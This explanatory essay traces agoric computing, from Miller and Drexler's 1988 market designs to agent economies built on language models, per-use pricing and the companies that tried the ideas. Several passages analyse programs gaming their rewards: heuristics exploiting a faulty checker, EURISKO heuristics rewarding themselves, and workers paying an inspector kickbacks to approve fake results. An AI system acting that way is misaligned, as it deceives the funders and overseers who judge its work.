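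The heuristics cannot change the funder, just as they could not change Lenat's protected level. But the funder judges only final results, while heuristics inside the system can invest in promising intermediate work and in better ways of judging that work. Miller and Drexler expected people paying real money for useful services to eventually replace the funder.

This arrangement moves EURISKO's weakness to the point where outside money enters the system, but does not remove it. If a funder pays for every mathematical proof that passes a faulty checker, the most profitable heuristic may be one that exploits the fault. That heuristic will keep earning real money until the funder notices.

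### Banks and local currencies

On a single machine, the software beneath the programs can keep all the balances. This is harder between machines whose owners distrust each other, because an owner could alter the records to give himself more money. In 1988 Miller and Drexler knew of no secure solution without a third party. In *Markets and Computation* they proposed banks that run on machines both sides trust. When the stress-analysis program pays the steel database, the bank moves 2 cents between their accounts and confirms the transfer to the database. Each confirmation adds overhead, so frequent trading partners have a reason to build up trust and check less often.

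Miller and Drexler thought a single standard currency was unnecessary and perhaps impossible. They expected many local currencies with exchange rates between them, and repeated Hayek's argument from the 1970s that this would keep money more stable.

Local currencies complicate the argument from conservation. In *Comparative Ecology*, only a currency's own mint can produce it, and the paper sets aside the effects of introducing new currencies as too complex. X and Y could open a mint and issue themselves a million units, but they couldn't pay the rent with them unless the landlord accepted them. The argument therefore depends on sellers being able to recognise worthless money. A respected mint could also abuse its position. If 1,000 units are in circulation and the mint secretly issues itself another 1,000, it can buy up to about half of what the currency will buy, at the expense of everyone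 else who holds it.

Blockchains such as Ethereum have since done without the trusted bank, but their rules for issuing currency hold only as long as most of the network follows them.

### Predators and traders

Miller and Drexler's idealised market requires encapsulation and names that nobody can forge, as well as conservation of money. Conservation alone does not produce a market, because it does not prevent theft. Energy is conserved in nature, yet animals take it from each other by force.

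Miller and Drexler compared such systems using the biologists' idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy, which they applied to broad types of behaviour. Once nearly everyone follows such a strategy, a few newcomers with a different one cannot take over. The table simplifies the comparison in *Comparative Ecology*.

| System | What multiplies | Measure of success | What tends to last |
|---|---|---|---|
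| Axelrod's tournament | Strategies | Points | Never defecting first, but punishing defection |
| Nature | Genes | Population, body mass and energy | Attack and defence |
| EURISKO | Heuristics | Interestingness | Rewarding oneself |
| Human markets | Firms and business ideas | Net worth | Productive selling and wary buying |
| Direct markets | Programs | Net worth | Productive selling and wary buying |

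Competition in nature can be very wasteful. Trees put much of their growth into trunks because their neighbours do the same, although a low carpet of plants could catch the same sunlight. Sellers also compete, but by offering buyers a better deal. Markets can also make larger changes, because an investor can support a new design through years of losses, whereas a species that becomes less fit for a while will usually die out before it reaches something better.

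Miller and Drexler expected dishonest sellers to do well at first in a new market, until wary buyers became common and drove them out. But checking for fraud costs money, and it saves less as fraud becomes rarer. Suppose a buyer can spend 0.1 cents to find out whether an answer from a steel database is false before paying 2 cents for it. If one answer in ten is false, checking saves 0.2 cents on average, which is more than it costs. If only one in fifty is false, it saves 0.04 cents, and careless buyers do better. When fewer than 5% of answers are false, careless buyers can become more common again and give dishonest sellers new victims.

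Fraud in such a market may settle at a low level rather than disappear. Similarly, in Miller and Drexler's simulation, unconditional cooperators survived alongside TIT FOR TAT once the defectors were gone.

### The direct market and its safety

When a business method succeeds in a human economy, the money goes to the people who use it. The method can't spend that money to spread, and people may copy it badly or forget it. Miller and Drexler called this an indirect market. In a direct market, the things that multiply receive the rewards themselves, so a successful program could buy more processor time and make copies of itself with small changes. Some of what the copies earned would go to the programs that designed them, so good design methods would spread too.

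Miller and Drexler thought direct markets would be safer than human ones, because encapsulation would rule out force and ownership of resources would prevent anything like air pollution. They acknowledged that selection would resemble "social darwinism" more closely than the evolution of human societies does, but only programs would lose.

These claims cover what programs can do to each other but leave out people who take no part in a trade. Suppose one program sells convincing fake invoices and another buys them to send to small companies. The sale is voluntary, neither program creates money, and encapsulation works perfectly, but the companies that pay the invoices lose money. In a direct market, the seller could use its profits to make more copies of itself. Preventing this would require laws that apply to the programs' owners, or limits on what programs may sell.

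*Comparative Ecology* lists fraud, monopoly, public goods and economic slumps as unsolved problems. A monopolist that raises the price of a steel answer from 2 cents to 10 breaks no rule of conservation or property. Stopping this would require determining which programs compete with each other and which business practices are unfair. Miller and Drexler didn't think voting would help much, since one vote per object would lead to vast numbers of objects created only to vote. They suggested building markets without safeguards against monopolies and slumps, then watching what happened. That is sensible for an isolated experiment but riskier for the market they eventually wanted, which would use real money.

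Programs can also collude to cheat a funder. Suppose a funder pays 10 cents for each result that an inspection program approves. A genuine result costs 8 cents to produce and a fake costs 1 cent. An honest worker earns 2 cents, while a dishonest one can submit a fake, pay the inspector 3 cents to approve it, and keep 6. The kickbacks that Miller and Drexler feared in EURISKO can therefore also occur in a system with conserved money, as long as someone outside keeps paying.

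### Teaching programs by paying them

Miller and Drexler also hoped that payments would help with an old problem in machine learning. In 1961 Marvin Minsky had asked how a program that wins a game of chess could divide the credit among perhaps a million decisions. Miller and Drexler expected programs in a mature market to negotiate their shares of a reward. Early programs might use something as simple as the bucket brigade, a method by the computer scientist John Holland.

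Each rule in Holland's system has a condition and an action. Rules whose conditions match the current situation bid based on their wealth. In a simplified version, the highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the rule that acted just before it, and the last rule to act collects any reward.

Suppose rules A, B and C must act in that order to earn a reward of 100. Each starts with 100 and bids a tenth of its wealth. A pays its bid to the operator.

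| After | A's wealth | B's wealth | C's wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 100 | 100 | 190 |
| Two runs | 100 | 109 | 271 |
| Three runs | 100.9 | 125.2 | 343.9 |

The reward makes C richer at once. C then bids more, which benefits B in the second run and A in the third, without anyone having to label A's action as useful.

In *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2001) point out that Holland's full system did not conserve money, which could lead to inflation. A 1987 design by Jürgen Schmidhuber did conserve money, though agents in one version could still steal from each other. He also let agents set their own bids, according to Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*.

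In the 1990s Eric Baum added strict property rights in a system he called the Hayek Machine. One agent at a time owns the right to act, and it collects any reward until it sells that right to the highest bidder. Rich agents can create child agents, give them starting money from their own funds and receive a share of their profits. The main test was a puzzle in which agents copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving blocks between three other stacks. Baum and Igor Durdanovic reported five agents that could together solve it for stacks of any height.

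Kwee and colleagues had trouble reproducing this result. When they supplied the five agents ready-made, their version built stacks of 20 blocks within 800 attempts and 30 within 1,000. When it had to find its own agents, it usually got no further than five blocks. Allowing the ready-made agents to have children, even without mutations, slowed progress considerably, probably because the newcomers always outbid the agents that already worked. So the payments could sustain a good solution without reliably leading to one.

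The system did better on a small maze in which two places looked identical but required opposite moves. After Kwee and colleagues added one bit of memory, the agents learned to record which side they had started from. This took about 1,000 attempts. The population had at times exceeded 1,000 agents, but it fell to eight. The agents' bids all settled at 100, the value of the reward, as they eventually would in the example with A, B and C.

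Chang, Kaushik and colleagues used second-price auctions instead in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Suppose the two highest bids for the next step are 10 and 7. The winner pays 7, but under their basic formula the previous agent receives credit for the winning bid of 10, which creates 3 units of money. They solved this by giving every agent a clone. Since the clone has the same abilities, it should make the same bid, and the winner then pays the full 10.

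They proved that if every agent bids the best total reward that can follow from its action, the group acts optimally and no agent can gain by changing only its own bid. The proof doesn't guarantee that agents will learn to bid this way. In their experiments, a version that conserved credit performed best. This is fairly direct evidence for Miller and Drexler's rule, although that version combined several design choices.

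### An economy of language models

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar economy of agents based on language models. All the agents in a test use the same model, but each has its own instructions about when to act and what to do. The highest bidder acts and pays the agent that acted before it, and the last agent receives the reward. Agents also pay rent and leave the population when they run out of money. New agents are either variants of rich ones or corrected versions of failed ones.

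On a set of mathematics problems, agents that could write only short passages improved from 15.9% correct to 57.0% in the best run. The average across runs was 43.9%, below the 51.9% scored by a single agent using the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, without these restrictions.

The economy did better on questions about company filings, where each agent could use only one of four tools. Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

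| Version | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Full economy | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without the auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without variants of successful agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without corrected versions of failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |
| Single agent with all the tools | 45.0% | 45.0% |

Replacing agents mattered much more than the auction did. This fits the evolutionary half of the 1988 proposal better than its claims about prices. Qi and colleagues also tried bids chosen by the model and bids tied to wealth, but fixed bids worked best. They connect this with Baum's finding that adjustable bids can produce speculative bubbles.

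None of these comparisons tested conservation. The economy does not strictly conserve money, because new agents receive starting funds that are not deducted from their parents' money in the published procedure. Each newcomer bids slightly more than its rivals to make sure it gets a trial, so some of this new money goes to whichever agent acted before it, even if that agent did nothing useful.

Qi and colleagues tested for one kind of monopoly by adding an agent that could use every tool. Its descendants multiplied briefly, then fell back to one while the specialists continued to grow. This is encouraging, but an agent with more tools is only one kind of possible monopolist, and this one could not buy out or exclude its competitors.

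Their analysis of collusion reaches the same result as the arithmetic for X and Y. Payments between cartel members cancel out, so bankruptcy is sure to eliminate the cartel only if every group of members that might survive loses money in dealings with outsiders. A cartel that at least breaks even may last and could become a monopoly. In the experiments, the reward came from the researchers' own scoring, which no agent could change with a bribe. A market that relies on paid inspectors would not have this protection.

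## Charging for each use of a program

New money enters an agoric system when people pay for work, and part of it goes to programmers as royalties. Miller and Drexler wanted users to pay a small royalty each time a program ran, instead of buying a copy once. Xanadu's designers planned to pay writers of documents in a similar way. Miller and Drexler expected royalties to change how people wrote software as well as how they bought it, because programmers would have more reason to build on each other's work.

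### The price of five components

In 1968 the mathematician Richard Hamming complained that programmers kept redoing each other's work "in a trivially different way". *Markets and Computation* suggests that selling copies of programs may have done more to cause this than any technical problem.

Suppose a programmer writes a simple program that combines five sophisticated ones, each of which sells for 100 dollars a copy. If the owner of one of them, a steel database, let her include it for 5 dollars, people who wanted only the database might buy her program to get it cheaply. Each owner therefore has a reason to charge the full 100 dollars, and her program has to cost at least 500 dollars, even if what it adds is worth only 20. The owners could agree to special terms, but people would have to negotiate each case. If she needs only a small part of each component, she may find it cheaper to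 rewrite those parts herself.

Now suppose each component earns 1 cent per use. She can charge 6 cents a run for her program, with 5 cents going to the components and 1 to her. Using the database through her program is no cheaper than using it directly, because the database's owner receives 1 cent either way.

Other programmers had similar ideas. In a 1991 magazine editorial, *If You Wanna Play, You're Gonna Have to Pay*, Erickson reported that Brad Cox, a pioneer of object-oriented programming, wanted to value code by how much people used it. Cox's model was the music industry, which had learned to charge radio stations for playing songs. Simmel and Godard described Kala, a data server with built-in tools for metering component use. But according to *Super Distribution and Electronic Objects* (1992), there was still no way to market small reusable components.

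### Frequent and occasional users

Selling copies also shuts out people who need a program only now and then. Suppose a program has 10 potential users who need it often and 100 who need it occasionally. Each frequent user has 400 jobs a year worth 1 dollar each and another 200 worth 10 cents each, so a copy is worth 420 dollars to him. Each occasional user has ten jobs worth 1 dollar each. Competition keeps the seller from charging more than 200 dollars a copy, and only the frequent users buy one. Cutting the price to 10 dollars would attract everyone but reduce the seller's revenue from 2,000 dollars to 1,100. (The figures are invented.)

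| | 200 dollars a copy | 40 cents a use | 60 cents a use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each frequent user pays | 200 | 160 | 240 |
| Each frequent user's net benefit | 220 | 240 | 160 |
| Each occasional user's net benefit | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Seller's revenue | 2,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Total benefit, including the seller's | 4,200 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

At 40 cents a use, the seller earns as much as before and all the users are better off. The frequent users give up the jobs worth only 10 cents each, which were worth 20 dollars a year to each of them, but they pay 40 dollars less. At 60 cents, each frequent user is 60 dollars worse off than with a copy, and the seller gains 1,000 dollars.

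The total rises by 800 dollars under either price, because the occasional users gain work worth 1,000 dollars and the frequent users lose work worth 200 dollars. Miller and Drexler thought the gain would probably outweigh the loss, but the result depends on the mix of users. With only 10 occasional users, the gain would be 100 dollars and the total would fall.

They also expected charging per use to increase competition. Someone who owns a copy of a program pays nothing to keep using it but has to pay a large sum to switch to a rival. With a charge per use, he can try the rival for a few cents, though he may still have to learn new commands and convert his files.

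### Remote machines and opaque boxes

A seller can't charge for each use if customers can copy the program and run it without paying. One remedy in *Markets and Computation* is to keep the program on a guarded remote machine and send customers only the results. Because networks were slow, Miller and Drexler suggested dividing programs in two. An engineer designing a bracket, for example, would draw and edit it with free software on their own computer, and the remote machine would do the heavy calculations.

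The other remedy is the opaque box, a sealed computer that the customer keeps at home or in the office. Its battery-backed memory holds a secret key, and sellers encrypt their programs so that only this key can unlock them. The box decrypts a program internally, runs it, and records the royalties in a small branch of an outside bank. If its sensors detect an attempt to open it, the box erases the key and everything else in its memory. Disks stay outside because the box couldn't erase them fast enough, so it encrypts whatever it writes to them. Sellers could give away discs full of encrypted programs and earn money only when people ran them. Miller and Drexler thought many users would pay a few hundred dollars extra for this.

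The 1988 proposal does not discuss a weakness in how this design handles keys. The key belongs to the manufacturer, and for one disc to work in every box, every box must have the same key or some way to obtain it. If all the boxes share one key, a thief who opens one box can decrypt everything sold for the others. Separate keys would limit the damage, but a program that leaks once can still spread as an ordinary, unencrypted copy.

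In the 1990s, IBM began selling something close to an opaque box, a sealed processor card that erases its keys when it detects tampering. Banks use similar devices to protect the keys behind payments. These devices are too specialised for running ordinary software, so Intel, AMD and Nvidia have built weaker protection into general-purpose chips. These chips isolate a program from the rest of the machine, encrypt data in memory, and can produce a signed statement of what they are running. Cloud companies mostly use them to assure customers that their data can't be read by the machine's operator.

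In 2025 academic researchers published three physical attacks on such chips: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, someone with access to the machine puts a small device between the processor and its memory. The equipment cost about 1,000 dollars or less, and in some cases the researchers recovered the secret keys that a chip uses to prove it is genuine. Intel and AMD replied that their protection does not cover attacks of this kind. That limit is tolerable in a guarded data centre but much worse for an opaque box, whose owner has it on his desk and could save money by breaking into it.

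### Paying by the token

Remote machines have been far more successful, and language models are now the clearest example. Companies such as OpenAI keep their most capable models on their own computers and charge by the token, a short piece of text, often only part of a word. In October 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page listed a price of 10 dollars per million tokens sent to the model and 50 dollars per million it produces. A request with 3,000 tokens in and 1,000 out costs 3 + 5 = 8 cents. The same request costs 4 cents with slower processing and 16 cents in a faster mode. GPT-6 Luna costs a hundredth as much per token, according to OpenAI's price table.

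These charges fit the 1988 prediction well. An occasional user can spend a few cents on a system that would be very expensive to build, and an urgent job costs more than one that can wait. Large organisations can also pay this way for ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, and some contracts now charge per token instead of per message. A web search adds 1 cent to the token charge, and a voice conversation adds 5 cents a minute. Other ChatGPT plans still include an allowance, with limits for each five-hour period and each week.

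A price per token is also less useful for planning than the price per answer that Miller and Drexler had in mind, because the customer doesn't know how many tokens an answer will take. A model can use more tokens if the customer asks it to reason for longer, which raises the bill even though the rate stays the same.

Customers who pay to use a language model pay one company, which sets the prices and owns or rents the whole service. The money doesn't flow through a chain of separately owned components. Language models show that people will pay for each use of a remote program, but they are weak evidence that such payments would encourage programmers to reuse each other's code.

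### Components that cost nothing

Programmers solved much of that problem by giving components away. Open-source licences let anyone use, change and pass on a program's code. Five free components cost nothing to license, which removes the problem of the 500-dollar program. Nobody has to count uses or prevent copying, and a programmer who finds a mistake can correct it.

Free sharing works even for components too small to be worth selling. In March 2016, a programmer withdrew a package called left-pad from a public collection, and thousands of other software projects failed to build. The package's 11 lines of code added spaces or other characters to the start of a piece of text. Charging royalties for it would probably have cost more in accounting than the code was worth.

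Academics rewarded useful software with reputation, which had already encouraged reuse. *Markets and Computation* suggests that companies may have kept starting from scratch because their incentives were different. Miller and Drexler did not expect companies to adopt the academic practice, but many now have, because they earn their money from something else, such as hardware or cloud services, and gain from sharing the cost of the underlying code.

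Free components can lack money for maintenance. OpenSSL, a free program that protects much of the traffic on the web, was receiving only about $2,000 a year in donations when researchers found a serious flaw in it in 2014. Even a tiny royalty would have paid for several full-time programmers. But if its developers had charged one from the start, companies might have chosen a free rival, and OpenSSL might never have become so common.

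### Why people dislike the meter

Payment per use also requires buyers to make many small decisions. In *Micropayments and Mental Transaction Costs* (1999), the computer scientist Nick Szabo cited Miller and Drexler's proposal and asked what would happen if the technical cost of a payment fell to zero. He argued that the buyer's effort would still prevent very small payments. He named three sources of this effort: people don't know what they will be able to afford later, they can't easily judge a product before buying it, and comparing it with the alternatives takes thought.

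In the example above, an occasional user pays 40 cents for a job worth 1 dollar and gains 60 cents. If her time is worth 20 dollars an hour and she spends two minutes deciding whether to run the program, the decision costs her about 67 cents, so she would be better off never considering it.

Checking the bill is another burden, because a summary can hide thousands of small false charges and few people will read a complete list. Szabo's *The Mental Accounting Barrier to Micropayments* had raised this problem three years earlier and also applied it to fine-grained markets for computer resources. Miller and Drexler's business agents could handle such decisions inside the machine, but somebody still has to decide what the final result is worth.

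People seem to dislike paying by use even when it saves them money. In *The case against micropayments*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2003) retells a story about the internet provider AOL, which charged by the hour until late 1996. A customer complained that AOL was cheating her with its hourly rate. Steve Case, who ran the company, looked up her account and told her that she would pay more under a flat price of $19.95 a month. She said she didn't care. After AOL introduced the flat price, the average customer's time online tripled within a year. Odlyzko estimates that switching to a flat price usually increases use by 50% to 200%.

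Higher use is good for a seller whose costs hardly depend on it, but it can also overload a network, which is why Miller and Drexler wanted prices. Odlyzko's main argument concerns payments made at the moment of purchase, and he excludes services that measure use and bill later, as electricity companies do. Token charges mostly work like electricity bills, so their success doesn't refute him, although he also expected subscriptions to be more important than metered bills. Subscriptions did become the main way to charge in much of online publishing. Axios' *The micropayments mirage* (2021) found that writers, podcasters and other people who earn money online relied largely on them rather than on fees for single items.

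### Why sellers like bundles

Sellers can have their own reasons to avoid charging per use. Bakos and Brynjolfsson (1999), in *Aggregation and Disaggregation of Information Goods*, consider a seller with 20 digital products that cost nothing to copy. Each person values each product at somewhere between 0 and 1 dollar, with every amount equally likely and no connection between one product and another. The best single price is 50 cents. Half the people buy each product, so the seller earns

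20 × 0.5 × 0.50 = 5 dollars per person.

The bundle is worth 10 dollars on average, and most people value it at close to that, because someone who has little use for one product will probably like another. At a price of 8 dollars, about 94% of people buy the bundle and the seller earns about 7.50 dollars per person. More people use the products, but the buyers keep about 2 dollars of the benefit each instead of 2.50. Bakos and Brynjolfsson showed in *Bundling Information Goods* that the same trade-off holds for any bundle of more than two such products.

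The result changes when each product costs something to supply. Let c be the cost in dollars of supplying one product to one person. With a very large bundle, the profit per product approaches 1/2 − c, because nearly everyone buys. If the seller charges for each product separately and payments cost nothing to process, the profit is (1 − c)²/4. Bundling is more profitable when

1/2 − c > (1 − c)²/4,

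which means when c is less than about 0.41, or 41 cents. The limit is much lower if most people have no use for most of the products. If nine people in ten place no value on any given one, the same formula puts it at about 2.6 cents, though Bakos and Brynjolfsson give 4.1.

This explains why software companies that sell copies often prefer bundles and subscriptions, while providers of language models charge by the token. Another copy of a spreadsheet program costs almost nothing, but every answer from a language model uses processor time. Bakos and Brynjolfsson note that a seller can combine a fixed fee with a charge that covers the cost of each use. They add that charging by use is profitable when the people who use a product most also value it most. This is true of the frequent and occasional users in the earlier example. Their model applies to a seller without close competitors, though,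 and a rival might win customers by selling the one product they want.

### When programs do the paying

Two protocols released in 2025 let software agents pay for services themselves. In x402, introduced by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, a program requests something from a website, which replies with the price. The program repeats the request with a signed payment attached, and the website checks the payment and delivers. The name comes from code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved in the 1990s but hardly anyone used. Google's Agent Payments Protocol mainly handles permission. A user signs a digital record of what an agent may buy and on what conditions, so that a seller or bank can later check whether the user authorised a purchase.

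A software agent can compare a hundred prices and make the purchase, so nobody has to watch the charges add up. A spending limit also removes much of the uncertainty about the bill. For a company's routine purchases, such as looking up the strength of a steel, this may resolve most of Szabo's objection, because the company can work out in advance what the information is worth.

For personal purchases, the agent has to know what its user wants, and Szabo doubted that people could explain this to software. People often discover what they prefer only when they see the choices. Language models make it easier to give instructions, but the assistants in Magentic Marketplace still usually took the first offer. Szabo also pointed out that a customer can't easily tell whether an agent that somebody else programmed is acting for her or for the seller. A signed record proves she gave permission but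 doesn't show whether the purchase was a good one.

Delegation can even make flat fees more attractive. If an agent misunderstands a task and queries the steel database 100,000 times at 2 cents each, the agent's owner owes 2,000 dollars. With a subscription, she owes nothing extra, and the database's owner bears the cost of the queries. Szabo made this point about buyers who delegate to any kind of agent.

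The number of payments through these protocols is a poor measure of demand, because anyone can write two programs that pay each other repeatedly. Sellers earning a steady income from strangers' agents would be better evidence. Even then, many sellers may choose subscriptions, since the profit from bundling doesn't depend on whether a person or a program makes the payment.

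## Companies and projects that tried to build it

After 1988, Miller and people he had worked with moved through a series of companies that each used part of the proposal. Most used software to run markets among people. Only two of the projects, an auction for network bandwidth and a file-storage network called Mojo Nation, had programs pay for computing resources.

### Xanadu and its royalties

Ted Nelson conceived Xanadu in the 1960s as a system for publishing documents with lasting links between them, and coined the word "hypertext" for the idea. *Interactive Computing* (2025) describes the system as always half-completed. Nelson wanted readers to pay a small royalty for whatever they read. A writer could quote another document by referring to the original instead of copying the words, so the system could identify whose text it was delivering and divide the payment.

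Suppose a reader pays 1 cent for a 10,000-character article that includes 2,000 characters from someone else's report. If royalties are divided by length, the article's author gets 0.8 cents and the report's author gets 0.2. Under the 1988 proposal, royalties for software components would also go to everyone whose work went into the result, but each owner would set a price.

Miller was working on Xanadu with Nelson by 1977. In an interview published by Agoric, his present company, he recalls meeting Drexler at a space industry conference in about 1979 and telling him about hypertext. Miller later explained to him how objects in a program protect their data, and Drexler replied that this was like Hayek's account of property rights. Miller says this exchange, more than anything else, led to the agoric papers.

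Autodesk, which makes the drafting program AutoCAD, took over Xanadu's development in 1988. John Walker, one of Autodesk's founders, predicted that it would be a product by 1989. But according to Gary Wolf's 1995 article in Wired, much of which Nelson disputed, the programmers decided to redesign the software instead of finishing an older version. Autodesk gave up its share in August 1992, before it had a product to sell. By then, Autodesk was describing Xanadu in *Farewell, Xanadu* (1992) as a server for linked documents that would suit groups working together, with no mention of royalties.

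Blockworks' *Project Xanadu* blames the technology of the time, which offered no way to make tiny payments and too little storage and computing power. Those limits are a good reason to doubt that the royalties would have worked in 1992, but they don't explain why a document server without royalties was still unfinished after four years of funding. The scale of the design and the decision to start again seem more important to that delay, and Xanadu's market never got far enough to be tested.

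### The American Information Exchange

Phil Salin, an economist who advised Xanadu, helped negotiate its deal with Autodesk. He also planned to start his own company, the American Information Exchange, or AMIX. Salin had studied the American long-distance telephone market and wondered how cheap communication and computing would change the economy. He expected companies to become smaller because they could buy expertise from each other instead of employing their own specialists. This follows from Coase's theory of the firm.

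The online services of the 1980s, such as CompuServe, sold information from one large company to many customers. Salin wanted the customers to sell to each other. Chip Morningstar, who led the AMIX engineers, recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Chip Morningstar* (2019) that Salin described this plan to Walker during the Xanadu negotiations, and that it excited Walker. Autodesk bought a majority of AMIX in June 1988, as Tech Monitor's *Autodesk Buys American Information Exchange Stake* (1988) reported.

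Within about a year, Walker had to remind his colleagues why they had done so. In *Understanding AMIX*, Walker (1989) argued that markets had spread from goods such as wheat to stock options and currency futures, but that there was still no market for information. He also pointed out that nobody could have measured the demand for plain-paper photocopies or overnight parcels before a company offered them. This is a fair warning about market research, but the same argument could be used to defend almost any new product. Walker accepted that AMIX could fail because of its technology, marketing or timing, and wrote that finishing the software would only give the idea a chance.

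AMIX customers used a dial-up connection to buy and sell market research, software and consulting. Reports and programs cost between 1 and 500 dollars, and consulting contracts could be worth up to 2,000 dollars. AMIX took 30% of the price but didn't forbid private sales, so two people who had met through AMIX could avoid the fee by making their next deal directly. To keep them as customers, AMIX had to offer something they couldn't easily arrange themselves.

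The American Information Exchange's main offering was a contract that a computer could partly carry out. *What Agoric Learned from the American Information Exchange About Online Markets* (Morningstar, 2020) gives the example of a customer who orders an article for 500 dollars, half in advance and half on delivery by the end of the month. The computer can transfer 250 dollars when the two sides agree, check the delivery date and transfer the rest. It can't determine whether the article is what the customer wanted, but it can record the negotiation, the terms and the article, and send them to a human arbitrator if there is a dispute.

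Encapsulation doesn't ensure that buyers and sellers keep their promises, so AMIX left the difficult part of that problem to people with authority over both sides. It also kept records of sellers' past deals and disputes. A buyer can't inspect a report before paying for it without learning what it says, so the buyer has to rely on the seller's reputation instead.

The service began a public pilot on 2 January 1992, three weeks after Salin's death, and planned an official launch for that autumn, according to a note on Fourmilab, Walker's website. In August AMIX announced that it had opened its first marketplace to the public, apparently referring to the same pilot. It also announced that Autodesk was giving up both AMIX and Xanadu. The press releases are dated 20 August, but Walker's note gives the date as 21 August. Carol Bartz, Autodesk's new chief executive, explained that neither company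 fitted Autodesk's core business. AMIX claimed that investors were interested, but it soon cut its staff and later closed.

AMIX took about three and a half years to reach a pilot and lost its funding less than eight months later. The immediate cause was a change of strategy at its parent company. Timing also hurt it, because every customer needed special software and a telephone connection to a service that few people had heard of. Walker called AMIX "an idea yet untested", which seems right. eBay's later success shows that strangers will trade through an online service that records reputations, but it is weaker evidence for Salin's market in expertise because people mostly buy physical goods on eBay.

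### Agorics Inc. and the George Mason group

Agorics Inc. took its name from the 1988 papers. Dean Tribble, who had helped design the AMIX contract, founded the company and was its chief technical officer. His colleagues included Norm Hardy, the creator of KeyKOS, an operating system that used capability security.

Agorics developed a programming language called Joule, in which everything happens by sending messages. Most languages carry out instructions in the order the programmer wrote them, but Joule runs each instruction as soon as the information it needs is available. If a drawing program looks up a steel's strength in one database and its price in another, it sends both requests at once, and only the step that uses both answers has to wait. This suits a network where the answers come from other people's machines at unpredictable times.

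Hardy and Tribble also designed a payment system, the Digital Silk Road, that could make payments of a few cents practical. Neighbours on a network keep a running balance and allow each other limited credit, whereas in the 1988 papers a bank confirms each payment. Suppose the engineer's program pays the steel database 2 cents per answer through one intermediary, and each pair of neighbours has a credit limit of 1 dollar. Each answer adds 2 cents to what the program owes the intermediary and to what the intermediary owes the database. Each pair needs to settle in ordinary money only once every 50 answers. If the engineer's program disappears, the intermediary loses at most 1 dollar.

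The company's clearest attempt to build a market inside a computer system was an automated auction for bandwidth on ATM networks, which carry data in small packets of equal size. Miller, Hardy, Tribble and two colleagues described it in *Market-Based Control*, a 1996 collection edited by Scott Clearwater. Bandwidth, like processor time, is lost if it isn't used, and its value to a user can change from one moment to the next.

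Agorics' work for clients was more conventional, because the traders were people or companies. According to Agoric's *Who We Are*, Tribble designed an information system for the brokerage Charles Schwab's active traders and an electronic contract system called WebMart for Sun Microsystems' laboratories. Microsoft later acquired Agorics, and Tribble helped to design Midori, an experimental Microsoft operating system that also used capability security. The sale is little evidence of whether programs can trade with each other, because the company made its money from other work.

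Don Lavoie, Howard Baetjer and William Tulloh, who wrote *High-Tech Hayekians*, ran the Agorics Project at George Mason University. They studied software as economists and did not build a computational market. Baetjer later wrote *Software as Capital*, a book on the economics of software development. Tulloh managed the marketplace at AMIX and later helped found Agoric.

### Electric Communities and the E language

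After AMIX, Morningstar started Electric Communities with Randy Farmer and Douglas Crockford, at first as a consulting partnership. Morningstar and Farmer had earlier built Habitat, an online world for the Commodore 64 home computer, and in about 1995 investors funded a much more ambitious one. Different people would run parts of this world on their own machines and add new kinds of objects to it. A visitor might bring an object written by a stranger into a place run by somebody else, and neither side could safely trust the other's code.

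This was the open system that the 1988 papers described, and the company developed a language called E for it. E drew heavily on Joule. It applied capability security even to objects on different machines and encrypted the messages between them. E's website, ERights, compares access to an object with a bearer instrument, a document such as a banknote that gives its rights to whoever holds it.

Miller, Morningstar and Bill Frantz showed in *Capability-Based Financial Instruments* (2000) that a short E program could create a conserved currency. One object, the mint, can issue money. Other programs hold purses, which are objects with private balances. To pay 10 units, a buyer creates an empty purse, moves 10 units into it from its own purse and sends the new purse to the seller. The seller then moves the money into a purse of its own. A transfer fails if the balance is too low or the two purses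 come from different mints. Programs that hold only purses therefore can't create money, though whoever controls the mint or its machine still can.

American export controls made E harder to distribute. Miller says the developers released it from the United States without its encryption. Tyler Close, a Canadian living on the Caribbean island of Anguilla, then worked out how to put the encryption back, and the complete version came from there.

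Electric Communities never finished its decentralised world. Its project manager, Marc Stiegler, who had previously managed Xanadu, showed each task's status with coloured boxes on a chart, and had to add purple for tasks that would require a doctoral thesis. Morningstar told the Computer History Museum that there were a lot of purple boxes, including some for tasks that everything else depended on, and that the problem was "way too hard" for a start-up.

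Morningstar is equally critical of the management. The company received another 10 or 11 million dollars late in its history and grew to about 195 employees. He thinks it should have dismissed 80% of its staff and kept the core engineers for another two years, though he admits that the result might have been the same. The company filed for bankruptcy on 5 March 2001. Its virtual world didn't depend on programs paying each other, so its technical problems and overspending aren't evidence against that idea.

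### Mojo Nation

Jim McCoy, an early employee of Electric Communities, later started the company behind Mojo Nation. Foresight Institute's *Finally anonymous e-cash* names him as a Senior Associate of the institute, which Drexler had co-founded, so he very probably knew of the 1988 proposal. McCullagh (2000), in *Get Your Music Mojo Working*, dates the company's founding to the summer of 1999, but a later account, *Mojo Nation*, dates it to early 2000.

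Mojo Nation stored files on its users' computers. Users earned a currency called Mojo by providing disk space, bandwidth or other services, and spent it to use other people's machines. Software agents on each computer handled the payments, some of which might be worth only a thousandth of a cent. McCoy hoped the payments would discourage people from downloading more than they contributed. He released a test version in July 2000 at DefCon, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas. People couldn't exchange Mojo for dollars through the system, although McCoy said this might come later, according to a message on the freehaven-dev mailing list.

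Mojo Nation came closest of these ventures to the market Drexler and Miller had described. It ran for 19 months, and over 100,000 people downloaded it. But *Experiences Deploying a Large-Scale Emergent Network* (Wilcox-O'Hearn, 2002) reports that in two separate months, between 80% and 84% of users stayed for less than an hour and never came back. For most of its life, the network had only 100 to 600 machines that returned regularly. Wilcox-O'Hearn, one of its programmers, thought people left mainly because they couldn't get the files they wanted, and each departure made more files unavailable.

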